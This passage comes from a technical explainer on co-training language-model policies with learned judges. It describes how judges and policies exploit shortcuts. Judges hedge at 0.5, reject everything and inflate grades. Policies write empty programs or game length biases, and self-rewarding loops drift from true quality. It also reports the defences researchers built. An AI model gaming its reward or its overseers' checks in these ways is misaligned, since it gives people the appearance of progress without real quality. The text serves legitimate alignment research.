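Both methods are proven to produce a final policy nearly as good as any policy that the comparisons cover well, given enough comparisons. The proofs guarantee little about better answers unlike any that have been compared, because a pessimistic judge won't score them highly without evidence. Pessimism is therefore most useful when the data already contain good answers. A policy meant to go beyond its data still needs new labels, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting preferences during training can overcome this limit, at a higher cost.

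## How does the judge exploit a frozen policy?

During a judge phase, the judge earns reward for correctly labeling whatever the frozen policy writes, and it may be able to do this using length alone. Suppose the policy writes 100 solutions, half of them right, and 45 of the wrong ones but only 5 of the right ones are over 500 words. A judge that rejects every solution over 500 words gives the correct verdict on 90 of the 100. The judge phase doesn't expose this shortcut, because the policy keeps writing long wrong solutions while its weights are fixed.

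### One verdict for everything

The judge's crudest shortcut is to ignore the solutions. If 10% of the policy's solutions are right, a judge that always answers "incorrect" is 90% accurate. But it gives every solution in a group the same score, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

*RL Tango*'s judge collapsed this way early in training, when most of the policy's solutions were wrong. The judge learns by GRPO from several assessments of the same solution, and each update makes the right verdict on that solution more likely. If 10% of solutions are right, a judge that can't yet tell right solutions from wrong ones gets nine updates towards "incorrect" for every one towards "correct". Once all its assessments of a solution agree, their verdicts earn the same reward, so the judge's own advantages disappear too and it has no gradient to recover with.

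The extra weight on the rarer kind of solution counters this:

weight ∝ 1 / √(number of solutions of that kind in the batch)

With 25 right solutions and 225 wrong ones, the weights are in the ratio 1/5 to 1/15, so each right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one. The total push towards "incorrect" falls from nine times the opposing push to three times. The judge still has to learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones before the remaining imbalance pushes it back to giving every solution the same verdict. Dividing by the count instead of its square root would balance the two sides exactly, but a handful of right solutions could then dominate an update.

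*RL Tango* keeps a moving average of these weights because the proportions of correct and incorrect answers change as the policy improves. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by always answering "correct".

Plain accuracy hides the problem. ProcessBench instead scores a judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. A judge that rejects everything has 0% accuracy on the flawless solutions, so it scores 0 however well it does on the flawed ones.

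### The safe middle score

A judge that outputs a number has another way to avoid committing itself. *V1* trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. The judge gives each program a score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Test cases supply the truth, 1 for a program that passes them all and 0 for one that doesn't. The natural reward for each score would be

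reward = 1 − |score − truth|

With this reward, the judge learned to score everything around 0.5. The paper's explanation is that a middle score is never very wrong, but the formula supports this only in part. If the judge believes that a program is right with probability p, its average reward is

p × score + (1 − p) × (1 − score)

A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. If p is 0.7, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, so a judge with any information loses reward by hedging. All scores earn the same on average only when p is exactly 0.5. The judge is therefore mainly at risk of getting stuck at 0.5 when it can't yet tell good programs from bad ones, because no other score would earn it more on average.

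*V1* removes the judge's incentive to score 0.5 by giving no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the truth. A score of 0.5 then gets zero, while guessing 0 or 1 at random gets 0.5 on average. The rule also encourages overconfidence, because a judge that is 60% sure an answer is correct still gets the most reward on average by scoring it 1. Penalising the squared error would make 0.6 the best score in that case, but it would also make 0.5 the best score for an uninformed judge.

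Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. In one of the paper's examples, an untrained judge that read programs one at a time gave the maximum score to 12 out of 16, although only 4 were correct. It then selected a program too slow to pass. When the same model read the programs in pairs, it picked a correct one. After training, a model that had learned to judge pairs also chose better among 16 of its own programs than one that had learned to judge single programs, by 6.5 to 7.3 points on three coding benchmarks. These results don't isolate the effect of the 0.2 threshold.

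### Empty solutions

*V1* describes a second collapse, in which the model starts to write empty or trivially wrong programs. The judge can confidently reject these and collect nearly the full reward. This happens even though test cases alone determine the reward for writing a program, and an empty program fails them. The likely reason is that one set of weights does both jobs, so an update meant for the judge also changes how the model writes. If all the programs for a problem fail, their test rewards tie at zero and do not counteract that change.

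A judge can settle on the safe middle score of 0.5 while the policy is frozen, but this loop requires the policy to change by writing emptier programs. If the judge and policy are separate models trained in strict turns, the judge phase alone therefore cannot produce the loop. *V1* has neither separate models nor strict turns, since it updates both roles together. Taking turns would not prevent the loop in a system with shared weights, such as *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, because its judge phase changes the policy too.

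The remedy is to train the judge only on pairs in which at least one program is correct, so it is never rewarded for a pair of empty programs. This rule also makes always answering "incorrect" less effective. If one of four programs is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, and each of those pairs has one correct and one incorrect program. Always answering "incorrect" would then be right half the time instead of three-quarters of the time. The rule doesn't similarly protect against always answering "correct" once most programs pass. It also means the judge learns nothing from problems the policy never solves.

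### Recognising who wrote the answer

Adversarial judges are trained to tell the policy's answers from an expert's, so they can succeed by using any consistent difference between the two, even one unrelated to quality.

Researchers met this problem in robotics before anyone applied the method to language models. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent tries to copy recorded demonstrations, and a discriminator acts as the judge. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives a typical reward, −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour came from the demonstrations.

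In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms this way from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. An agent that could lift a block failed when the researchers added two other blocks to the scene. The extra blocks were irrelevant to the task, but the discriminator could use their positions to recognise the demonstrations. The standard method also performed worse when the researchers changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations.

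The problem grows as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can identify the agent by its fumbling. Once the agent lifts the block as well as the expert does, only irrelevant differences remain, so the discriminator has to rely on them and its scores no longer measure how well the agent performs the task.

The same could happen with text. The earlier calculation for Bou and colleagues' method, in which an ideal discriminator gives a right answer a score of 1/(1 + p), assumes that the expert and the policy write the right answer in the same form. If the reference answers are written as "4" and the policy always writes "x = 4", an ideal discriminator gives the policy's right answers a score of 0, the same as its wrong ones.

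Żołna and colleagues doubt that general measures against overfitting can solve this. An irrelevant feature may be simpler to learn than a relevant one, and a penalty on complexity would then favour the irrelevant one. They instead collect images that can be told apart only by irrelevant features, such as the opening frames of each attempt, before the arm has done anything. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, they reverse its loss on them until it no longer relies on those features. They also cut the agent's attempts short, so that successful behaviour stays rare among the examples labelled as the agent's. With both measures, the agent learned to lift the block despite the distractions.

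*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) addresses the same weakness with a penalty meant to make the discriminator rely only on causal features. It defines spurious features as those that do not generalise beyond the training data, and warns that a policy trained on them may settle into meaningless behaviour.

For text, pairs of correct answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, might serve the same purpose as the opening frames. A judge that can tell which answer is the expert's must be using style. Building such pairs requires a way to know that both answers are correct, and many adversarial loops are designed to avoid needing one.

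A language policy has one advantage over a robot. Żołna and colleagues point out that a robot can't change the lighting in the room, while an image generator controls everything its discriminator sees. A language model also controls its whole text, so it can at least remove a mark that gives it away.

### How RARO keeps the judge on the question

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tested several defences in a language model. Its method, RARO, uses one Qwen2.5 model as both policy and judge. The judge reads a question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. It earns 1 for a correct pick, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.55 for a tie on maths problems. The policy earns 1 if the judge mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

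The judge can declare a tie when both answers are equally good. Otherwise it would have to guess, and a perfect policy would receive a random reward of 0 or 1 every time. The judge does better by declaring a tie when its chance of picking the expert is below 55%. In the working system, about 70% of verdicts were ties after 150 updates, leaving about 30% to guide the policy.

This also gives the judge a new verdict it can return for every input. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict, it declared a tie every time. The rewards would favour this if the judge couldn't reach 55% accuracy without reasoning.

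Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the policy's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of maths problems. The untrained model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 29.6%.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and judge | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Judge sees one answer instead of two | 36.9% |
| Judge gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
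| Judge trains only on current answers | 35.4% |

The paper concludes that every component is essential, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two figures has an error of about 2.7 points if we treat them as independent. The last two rows show the clearest results. The gains from sharing weights and from the tie option could be due to chance.

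The complete method draws half of the judge's examples from a store of all the policy's past answers, so that the judge doesn't forget the policy's old tricks. Without the store, the judge's reward began to swing widely after about 300 updates, and the judge ended up declaring ties.

Limiting what the judge can read is another protection. On DeepMath it sees only the two final answers, such as "y = x", not the reasoning behind them. Such short expressions have little style to recognise. Style matters much more in poems, and Cai and colleagues found training on them less stable. Both roles' rewards oscillated during training, as did the quality score on held-out prompts, although that score trended upwards overall. They compare this with image discriminators that overfit to temporary artefacts. The difference between maths and poetry is consistent with the judge recognising style, but taste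 in poetry is also harder to define, and the researchers leave open which explanation is right.

The method still produced better policies. A policy with 7 billion weights improved its accuracy on DeepMath from 44.2% to 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for training on an answer key. GPT-5 picked the policy's poems over the human originals 25% of the time, up from 1.2% before training. This is only indirect evidence about frozen policies, because RARO's final version updates both roles in the same batch.

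### Recognising the newer answer

If a loop labels the policy's later answers as better, as *EvoLM* does, the judge could learn to recognise which answer is newer. During a judge phase, all the newest answers come from one frozen version of the policy, so they share its habits. Perhaps the last policy phase made answers longer, or taught the policy to open with a summary of its method. The judge would then earn reward for preferring those features, even when the newer answer is wrong.

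This is inferred from how the pairs are built, not from an experiment. *EvoLM*'s design limits the shortcut somewhat, because to use it the rubric writer would have to express the newer answers' habits as written criteria. The share of criteria with expected values also grows, which suggests that at least some criteria concern substance.

But the policy trained on the previous rubrics, so its newer answers contain more of whatever those rubrics rewarded. Rewarding the rubric writer for preferring newer answers could therefore teach it to reward the same features again, whether they are good or bad.

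In most training pairs, the newer answer may also be the better one, so the judge's reward during training can't show whether it has learned to prefer correct answers or just newer ones. A researcher with an answer key could easily test this, even if the key was never used in training, by collecting pairs in which the older answer is right and the newer one is wrong, then counting how often the judge prefers each. A judge that has learned correctness should choose the older answer.

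### Learning one policy's answers too well

A judge that trains for a long time on one frozen policy can learn dozens of shortcuts subtler than a word count, such as which lemmas the policy misuses or which kinds of problem it usually fails. These regularities hold for that policy but may stop holding after the next policy phase. Razin and colleagues saw a mild form of this in judges trained only on one policy's answers, which were worse at grading other models' answers.

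*V1* makes a more direct comparison between two versions of a model. One learned to judge from the programs it was currently writing. The other learned from a fixed set of programs that the original model had written before training began, eight for each problem, while its own program writing kept improving. The first version was better at selecting correct programs on all three coding benchmarks. Training on programs from a fixed policy therefore produced a worse judge, but this doesn't show whether that judge had learned false regularities or had never seen the mistakes the policy made later.

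Researchers can test whether the judge is learning the frozen policy's habits by having it grade another model's answers to the same questions after each judge phase. If its accuracy rises on the policy's answers and falls on the other model's, it probably is learning those habits.

In an adversarial loop, a long judge phase may also let the discriminator learn to separate the two sources perfectly, because the frozen policy can't respond. Suppose the discriminator gives four of the policy's answers D values of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.002. The reward −ln(1 − D) is then almost equal to D for each answer. GRPO would magnify the small differences into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, though they may be only noise. RARO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so with scores like these the policy would hardly change. Bou and colleagues guard against both outcomes by skipping the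 judge's updates when it is already too accurate.

### What the next policy phase makes of a shortcut

When the roles switch, the judge's shortcut becomes part of the reward. At the start of the policy phase, the judge that rejects everything over 500 words passes 50 of the 100 solutions, 45 of which are right. The policy then learns to write shorter solutions. If all 100 end up under 500 words and half are still right, the judge passes all of them. The average score has doubled and the judge's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%, but true quality hasn't changed. Quality may even fall if the policy shortens its solutions by leaving out steps it needs.

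A style fingerprint works the same way. The policy copies the expert's mark and earns a higher score without a better answer. The very long answers that Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator encouraged may be an example. If the judge prefers recent habits, the policy exaggerates them. If the judge has memorised which kinds of problem the policy fails, it can mark down correct solutions to those problems, which discourages the improvement that training is meant to produce.

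Constant verdicts and middle scores are less dangerous because they give the policy little to optimise, but small differences in reward can remain. If *RL Tango*'s judge marked every step incorrect, the method's normalisation would still favour solutions with more steps, so the policy could raise its reward by splitting its work into smaller steps.

Step scores are especially exposed to shortcuts because the judge's own reward depends only on its final verdict. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) objects to step rewards from jointly trained judges partly for this reason, arguing that such rewards are hard to align with the true outcome and so give the policy unreliable updates. It adds that the policy can't learn what went wrong from a single number, since an arithmetic slip and a missing argument may both score 0.2.

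Their system trains a judge much as *RL Tango* does, but the judge's scores never enter the policy's reward. When all the policy's attempts at a question fail and the judge correctly rejects one, the judge's comments identify the first faulty step. The policy then tries again from each point up to that step, with the comments in view, and the system grades the new attempts only against the answer key. If bad comments lead every new attempt to fail, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

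The policy solved 84.6% of MATH-500, compared with 81.4% for *RL Tango* and 74.6% for training on the answer key alone. When Zhang and colleagues put step rewards back into their system, accuracy fell to 82.6%. That 2-point drop is 10 problems out of 500 and is smaller than the sampling error of about 2.3 points, so it is weak evidence that step rewards do harm. *RL Tango* used step rewards and still did much better than training on the answer key alone.

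A different measurement supports the criticism more strongly. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether their judge located errors correctly. The judge did so 8% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. Their Qwen judge starts from the same base model as *RL Tango*'s, has the same warm-up of 40 updates, and improves at final verdicts at nearly the same rate. *RL Tango*'s step marks are therefore probably also poor at first, when its schedule gives them the most weight.

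Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that their design guarantees harmless improvement, because a retry that reaches the right answer through faulty working still earns the full reward. But the design seems to limit the damage from a bad judge. With an untrained, frozen judge, the policy reached 75.2%, no worse than without a judge. This protection comes from the answer key, so every question the policy trains on needs a known answer.

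## What happens when nothing outside the loop corrects the judge?

In a self-labelled loop, which has no outside labels, each policy phase makes the policy's answers more alike. The judge then retrains on this narrower set, with labels that repeat its earlier preferences. If the judge overrated confident openings before, the new labels still favour them, and most answers now have one. The judge also no longer trains on the kinds of answer the policy has stopped writing, so its scores for those can move in any direction. Over several cycles, the policy's answers increasingly match the judge's preferences while their true quality stalls, which is called drift.

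When an adversarial loop fails, the rewards can swing back and forth because each side responds to the other's success, as happened when Cai and colleagues trained on poems. In a self-labelled loop, neither side opposes the other, so both can earn nearly the full reward at once, and the curves that a developer would normally monitor rise smoothly.

Wang and colleagues say this mutual adaptation is one cause of reward hacking, because it often stabilises blind spots that the judge and the policy share. Their survey also lists co-evolution as a defence. The two claims are compatible because retraining removes a blind spot only if the new labels expose it.

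### More confident, but not more correct

The simplest self-made label is the policy's own confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. One model is therefore both policy and judge. Each round trains it to raise this reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. If the penalty has strength λ, the best possible update is

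new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/λ)

When λ is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, suppose the policy gives the three possible answers to each of 100 questions probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The most likely answer is right on 60 of the questions, and the second most likely is right on the other 40.

| Round | Most likely answer | Second answer | Average reward | Accuracy over all 100 questions |
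|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | −0.94 | 46% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% | −0.77 | 51% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | −0.61 | 54% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | −0.41 | 57% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | −0.13 | 59% |

Accuracy does improve at first, but it can never pass 60%. On the 40 questions where the policy's most common answer is wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to 3%, while the reward rises exactly as much as it does on the other 60. Sampling the original policy many times and taking the most common answer would also give 60% accuracy, without any training.

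Fu and colleagues prove results about how reliably such a loop sharpens a policy when it learns from a limited number of samples. They measure the policy's lack of confidence as

κ = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the most likely answer)

In the example, κ falls from 2 to 1.03. The paper shows that, in hard cases, any method that uses one round with n samples has a failure rate of at least roughly √(κ × log(number of candidate policies) / n), so a single round is unreliable when the policy starts out very unsure. The effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially with more rounds.

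However, "failure" in the single-round theorem means that the policy gives its most probable answer a probability of one half or less, so a policy that assigns 97% probability to a wrong answer counts as a success. The theorems explain why repeated self-rewarding can make a policy stable and consistent. They don't show that the policy becomes more accurate, because its accuracy depends on how often its most probable answer was right to begin with.

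### A loop small enough to measure exactly

The true quality of a language model's output is hard to measure, so it is hard to tell whether the policy has stopped improving or the judge has got worse. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, avoids this problem with a tiny loop in which the policy writes four-symbol sequences from an alphabet of eight, giving 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. Both models are small recurrent networks, and Sarr trains the judge beforehand until its scores partly match true quality.

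With so few outputs, a program can add up results over all of them instead of sampling. Sarr tracks four quantities:

- the policy's average true quality, weighting each output by its probability
- the average score that the judge gives the policy's outputs, weighted in the same way
- the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, which is 1 if the judge puts outputs in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated
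- the policy's entropy, which is highest when all outputs are equally likely and zero when the policy always writes the same one

In the baseline, the judge retrains on the policy's data after every policy update. Sarr ran it with five random seeds. True quality jumped in the first iteration and then barely moved, and one seed got stuck at a much worse level than the others. By the third iteration, the policy was almost always writing the same output. The judge's correlation with true quality fell sharply at first and never recovered, but the judge's average score for the policy's outputs kept rising until the end of the run.

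Sarr then tried several changes to the loop:

| Version | Mean true quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge reset periodically | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, plus a 5% labelled correction set | 1.977 | 0.715 |
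| Judge anchored to true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The last row is an upper bound, because no real loop has direct access to true quality. It shows that the policy network could do much better than 1.594, so the baseline's plateau came from the training signal.

Freezing the judge prevented drift and kept its correlation with true quality at 0.718, well above the baseline's 0.449, but the policy ended at almost the same quality as the baseline's. Updating the judge occasionally worked better than either freezing it or updating it as often as the baseline did. Sarr argues that a slower judge gives the policy more time to explore before its outputs narrow, but that alone doesn't explain why a judge that never changes did no better than the baseline.

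The gain from averaging several judges may come entirely from avoiding the one bad seed. According to Sarr, the average removed that outlier without raising the level the other runs reached. If the four ordinary baseline runs ended near 1.75, the bad one must have ended near 1.0, and avoiding it would account for the whole gain. The slower judge's 1.912 is above 1.75, so it probably improved the ordinary runs too.

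The correction set contains randomly chosen outputs labeled with their true quality, so its labels come from outside the loop. Sarr calls the set a toy version of meta-rewarding, a language-model method described below, but meta-rewarding has no outside labels. The set added only 0.065 to what the slower judge achieved alone, and it helped mainly when combined with slower updates.

This is one author's blog post about a toy experiment without language, prompts or real language models. Sarr also reports only the best setting for each change, such as the best of three update frequencies, which biases the comparison with the baseline in favor of every change. The experiment establishes that drift can happen in the way described, with the internal score rising long after true quality has stopped improving. It can't be used to estimate how fast or how badly a large model would drift.

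### Self-rewarding language models

The best-known language-model version comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024), which used Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, as both policy and judge. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and gave each one three scores out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

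Before the loop's first round, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of grading, which they had filtered to agree with human rankings. The grading examples raised the model's agreement with human preferences on pairs of answers from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds added only another 3 points, bringing it to 81.7%.

The policy improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate rose from 9.9% before self-rewarding to 15.4% and then 20.4%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. The researchers also preferred the later models when they compared answers blind on 50 prompts.

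Tests with fixed answers give a less favourable picture:

| Benchmark | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

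Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, but four of the five scores fell in both rounds, while the model's verdicts and GPT-4's both suggested progress. The declines don't prove that the judge had drifted, because they are small, training on human preferences can cause similar ones, and the training prompts had little to do with these skills. But nothing in the loop would have detected the losses.

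### A judge of the judge

In the original method, the model gets no training in judging after the seed examples. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the "meta-judge." The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt, grades its answer 11 times, and then compares pairs of these gradings, choosing the one it considers more accurate. It then trains as a judge on the preferred gradings and as a policy on the preferred answers.

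After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The older self-rewarding method, with the same length controls, reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, the newer method scored 29.1% and the older one 27.3%, with overlapping error margins.

The paper reports that when two gradings of an answer gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The preferred gradings became training data, so the judge learned to give higher scores. Its average score for answers from the original, untrained model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Since that model had not changed, the whole increase was grade inflation. The meta-judge also began to favour whichever grading came first, choosing it 68% of the time, up from 44%.

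Score inflation does no harm if every score rises equally, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. But the scale stops at 5, so scores bunch near the top, which makes it harder to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging role only in the first two rounds, and they name the meta-judge's position bias as an obstacle to further progress.

Human rankings of answers to 190 prompts give an outside check on the judge, which agreed with them 63.2% of the time before the loop, 66.6% after two rounds and 63.0% after four. With so few prompts, the rise and fall may be partly chance. Agreement with GPT-4 on a separate set of answers held up better, so the loop may have brought the judge's judgments closer to another language model's but not to people's. The paper's explanation for the fall is that the policy's answers had moved away from the human-written ones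 in the test.

Later work ran into similar limits. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found that its own method and a self-judging baseline both got worse in the third round. On one Llama model, the baseline's length-adjusted win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. That loop reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the decline. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on maths. Its own method has the model judge single reasoning steps, after preparing it with annotated examples of such judgements.

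### What happens without preference data

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, train one model as "player" and "referee" with a mixture of three kinds of data. A rule checks the answers to maths and coding problems. For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers and gives each a score, which becomes its reward. The third kind trains the referee directly, by asking the model to score answers whose correct ranking is already known from human or AI preferences. Its reward is

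reward = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If the model puts five of six pairs in the right order, it earns 4/6, or 0.67. The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended prompts, so the model learns to judge from known answers before it rewards itself.

With equal amounts of each kind of data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for a policy trained against a separate, frozen reward model and 41.6 for the untrained model. The paper also reports that the model became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. But the 44.8 and the 85.2 come from different training runs. The run that scored 85.2 had no open-ended prompts, so that model never rewarded itself. It learned to judge from labelled preferences and checkable problems.

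When Lu and colleagues removed the preference data and kept the other two kinds, the RewardBench score was only 62.4:

| Training data | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 |
| Checkable problems and open-ended prompts | 62.4 |
| Preferences and open-ended prompts | 84.7 |
| Preferences and checkable problems | 85.2 |

The paper calls the judge's score of 62.4 "catastrophic" and concludes that a base model can't become a reliable judge from self-generated rewards alone. The score is poor but still 5 points above the base model's, so training improved the judge overall without making it reliable. Its score on the safety questions fell slightly, though, from 65.8 to 61.4.

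This run is also an incomplete test of drift. It kept the answer keys for maths and coding, and the paper gives no AlpacaEval score for it, so we don't know how the weak judge affected the policy's open-ended answers. The table does support the conclusion that the model became a good judge because of the labelled rankings, not because it rewarded itself.

### Rewarding a judge for consistency

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports gains without any outside signal. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair of them four times. An answer's reward is roughly the share of its comparisons that it wins. These results also rank the four answers, and as judge, the model earns 1 for each verdict that agrees with the ranking and −1 for each that contradicts it. Both roles update together, so neither is frozen for a whole phase, and there is no KL penalty.

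The judge's reward measures consistency, which is useful if the judge's errors are random. A judge that picks the better answer 70% of the time will usually produce a sensible ranking from many comparisons, and training it to follow that ranking removes some of the noise. But the reward doesn't penalize a consistent bias. A judge that always prefers the more ornate story earns the full reward, because its verdicts never contradict one another.

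One of the paper's ablations probably shows this happening. In the full method, half of the comparisons present the two answers in reverse order. Without that precaution, the judge came to prefer whichever answer came second. Suppose the answers A, B, C and D always appear in that order and the judge always picks the second of a pair. D then beats the others, C beats A and B, and B beats A. This ranking is perfectly consistent, so the judge earns the full reward while ignoring the answers' content. Swapping the order makes every pair a tie, and the reward drops to zero.

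A second precaution is to count only comparisons between answers of similar length and give shorter winners more credit. Summaries stayed around 600 tokens with this precaution but soon grew past 1,000 without it. The researchers could block both shortcuts because they already knew that language models tend to favour answers that are long or appear in certain positions, but they would have no such safeguard against an unfamiliar bias.

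The judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 during training. Ignoring ties, this means the share of verdicts agreeing with the ranking grew from about 73% to 80%. Ou and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable judgement, but the figure would also rise if the judge were drifting.

The evidence that the policy improved comes from other models' verdicts. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. When GPT-4o compared the trained model with the original, the trained model won 62.8% of the time on news summaries and 61.5% on stories, counting each tie as half a win. Removing the judge's reward for consistency lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 54.5%, so that reward appears to help.

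These evaluators are outside the loop, but they apply much the same standards. For general questions, the judge's instructions in training follow AlpacaEval's. For summaries, GPT-4o in the published example applies the four criteria that the judge used in training, including factuality. In that example, the trained model summarises a football report and mentions a "need for summer transfers". The report says only that there is work to do in the summer, yet GPT-4o cites the remark as a point in favour of the summary's accuracy. This is only one case, but a policy could learn to add such plausible details if neither its judge nor its evaluator penalises them. The paper has no human evaluation of the results and no test with an answer key.

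Training was also short. The win rates were still rising after 48 steps, so the results can't rule out a later plateau or decline.

The paper contains useful evidence about the older methods as well. For a fair comparison, Ou and colleagues left out the human-labelled seed examples when they trained Qwen3-8B with self-rewarding and meta-rewarding:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
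|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, no seed labels | 51.3% | 50.0% | 51.2% | – |
| Meta-rewarding, no seed labels | 54.7% | 53.8% | 53.8% | 52.5% |

The untrained model scored 52.4%. Self-rewarding never beat that score, and meta-rewarding gained about two points in the first round but lost them by the fourth. The seed examples may therefore have been essential to the original results. But Qwen3-8B started out much stronger than Llama 2, so it had less room to improve. A competing team also ran these baselines, using settings designed for other models.

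### What still anchors these loops

A training loop that generates its own labels usually still includes something fixed from outside. Some of these fixed elements provide information about true quality, while others only limit how much the models can change.

The starting model belongs to the first group. Qwen3-8B had already learned from human text and from further training as an assistant, so its first verdicts were much better than chance. A self-labelled loop can draw on this knowledge and make the model apply it more consistently, as in the example where accuracy rose from 46% to 59%. The judge's instructions also contain information from outside the loop, because a person decided that summaries should be factual and concise and wrote that into the prompt. The wording of a grading prompt can matter a lot. When Yuan and colleagues tested two prompts with the same model, its verdicts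 matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with one and 26.6% with the other.

An outside model can also help decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues saved their model every 200 steps and used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to compare the saved versions and decide which to keep. Claude's verdicts never became training labels, but they let the researchers reject a version that had started to get worse.

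A frozen scorer, such as the one in *EvoLM*, belongs mainly to the second group. It can't drift with the rubric writer, but nothing corrects its own errors.

A KL penalty is similar, and its effect depends on the reference model. In the example based on Fu and colleagues' loop, the reference moved with the policy every round, as in iterative GRPO, so the total distance had no limit. If the reference stays fixed at the original policy, the update becomes

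new probability ∝ original probability × (old probability)^(1/λ)

With λ at 2, repeated rounds settle at the squares of the original probabilities, the same result as the first round in the earlier table. The policy stops at 60% confidence in its most probable answer and 51% accuracy. With λ at 1 or below, it still collapses onto its most probable answers. A strong fixed penalty therefore prevents the worst losses on the 40 questions where the most probable answer is wrong, but it also prevents most of the gain on the other 60, because it cannot distinguish between the two groups.

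*SERL* and *URPO* use no KL penalty. *URPO* relies on labelled data instead, while *SERL* relies on its starting model, written criteria, safeguards against known biases and a short training run. Losing an informative anchor can hurt performance, as Ding and colleagues found when they removed the pre-built rubrics from their medical system.

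## Does the alternation settle, and how often should the two switch?

The alternation has settled when further cycles barely change the policy's answers or the judge's scores. Good labels do not guarantee this, because every phase changes what the other side trained on. Whether it settles depends mainly on whether the two rewards conflict and how much each side changes before the switch.

### The smallest adversarial game

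Suppose an adversarial judge can tell a policy's answers from an expert's only by their length. Let x be how much longer the policy's answers are, and let y be the judge's penalty per unit of extra length. The policy's penalty is xy, which training the policy lowers and training the judge raises. If the policy's answers are shorter than the expert's, x is negative, and the judge raises xy by making y negative, which rewards length. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, where the lengths match and the judge ignores length.

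With a step size of 0.5, the updates are

new x = x − 0.5y

new y = y + 0.5x

If both sides update at once, each formula uses the old values. The squared distance from the solution then becomes

(x − 0.5y)² + (y + 0.5x)² = 1.25(x² + y²)

The pair's squared distance from the solution at (0, 0) grows by a quarter at every step. From (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 1) and (0.25, 1.375), and after 20 steps it is 9.3 away from the solution.

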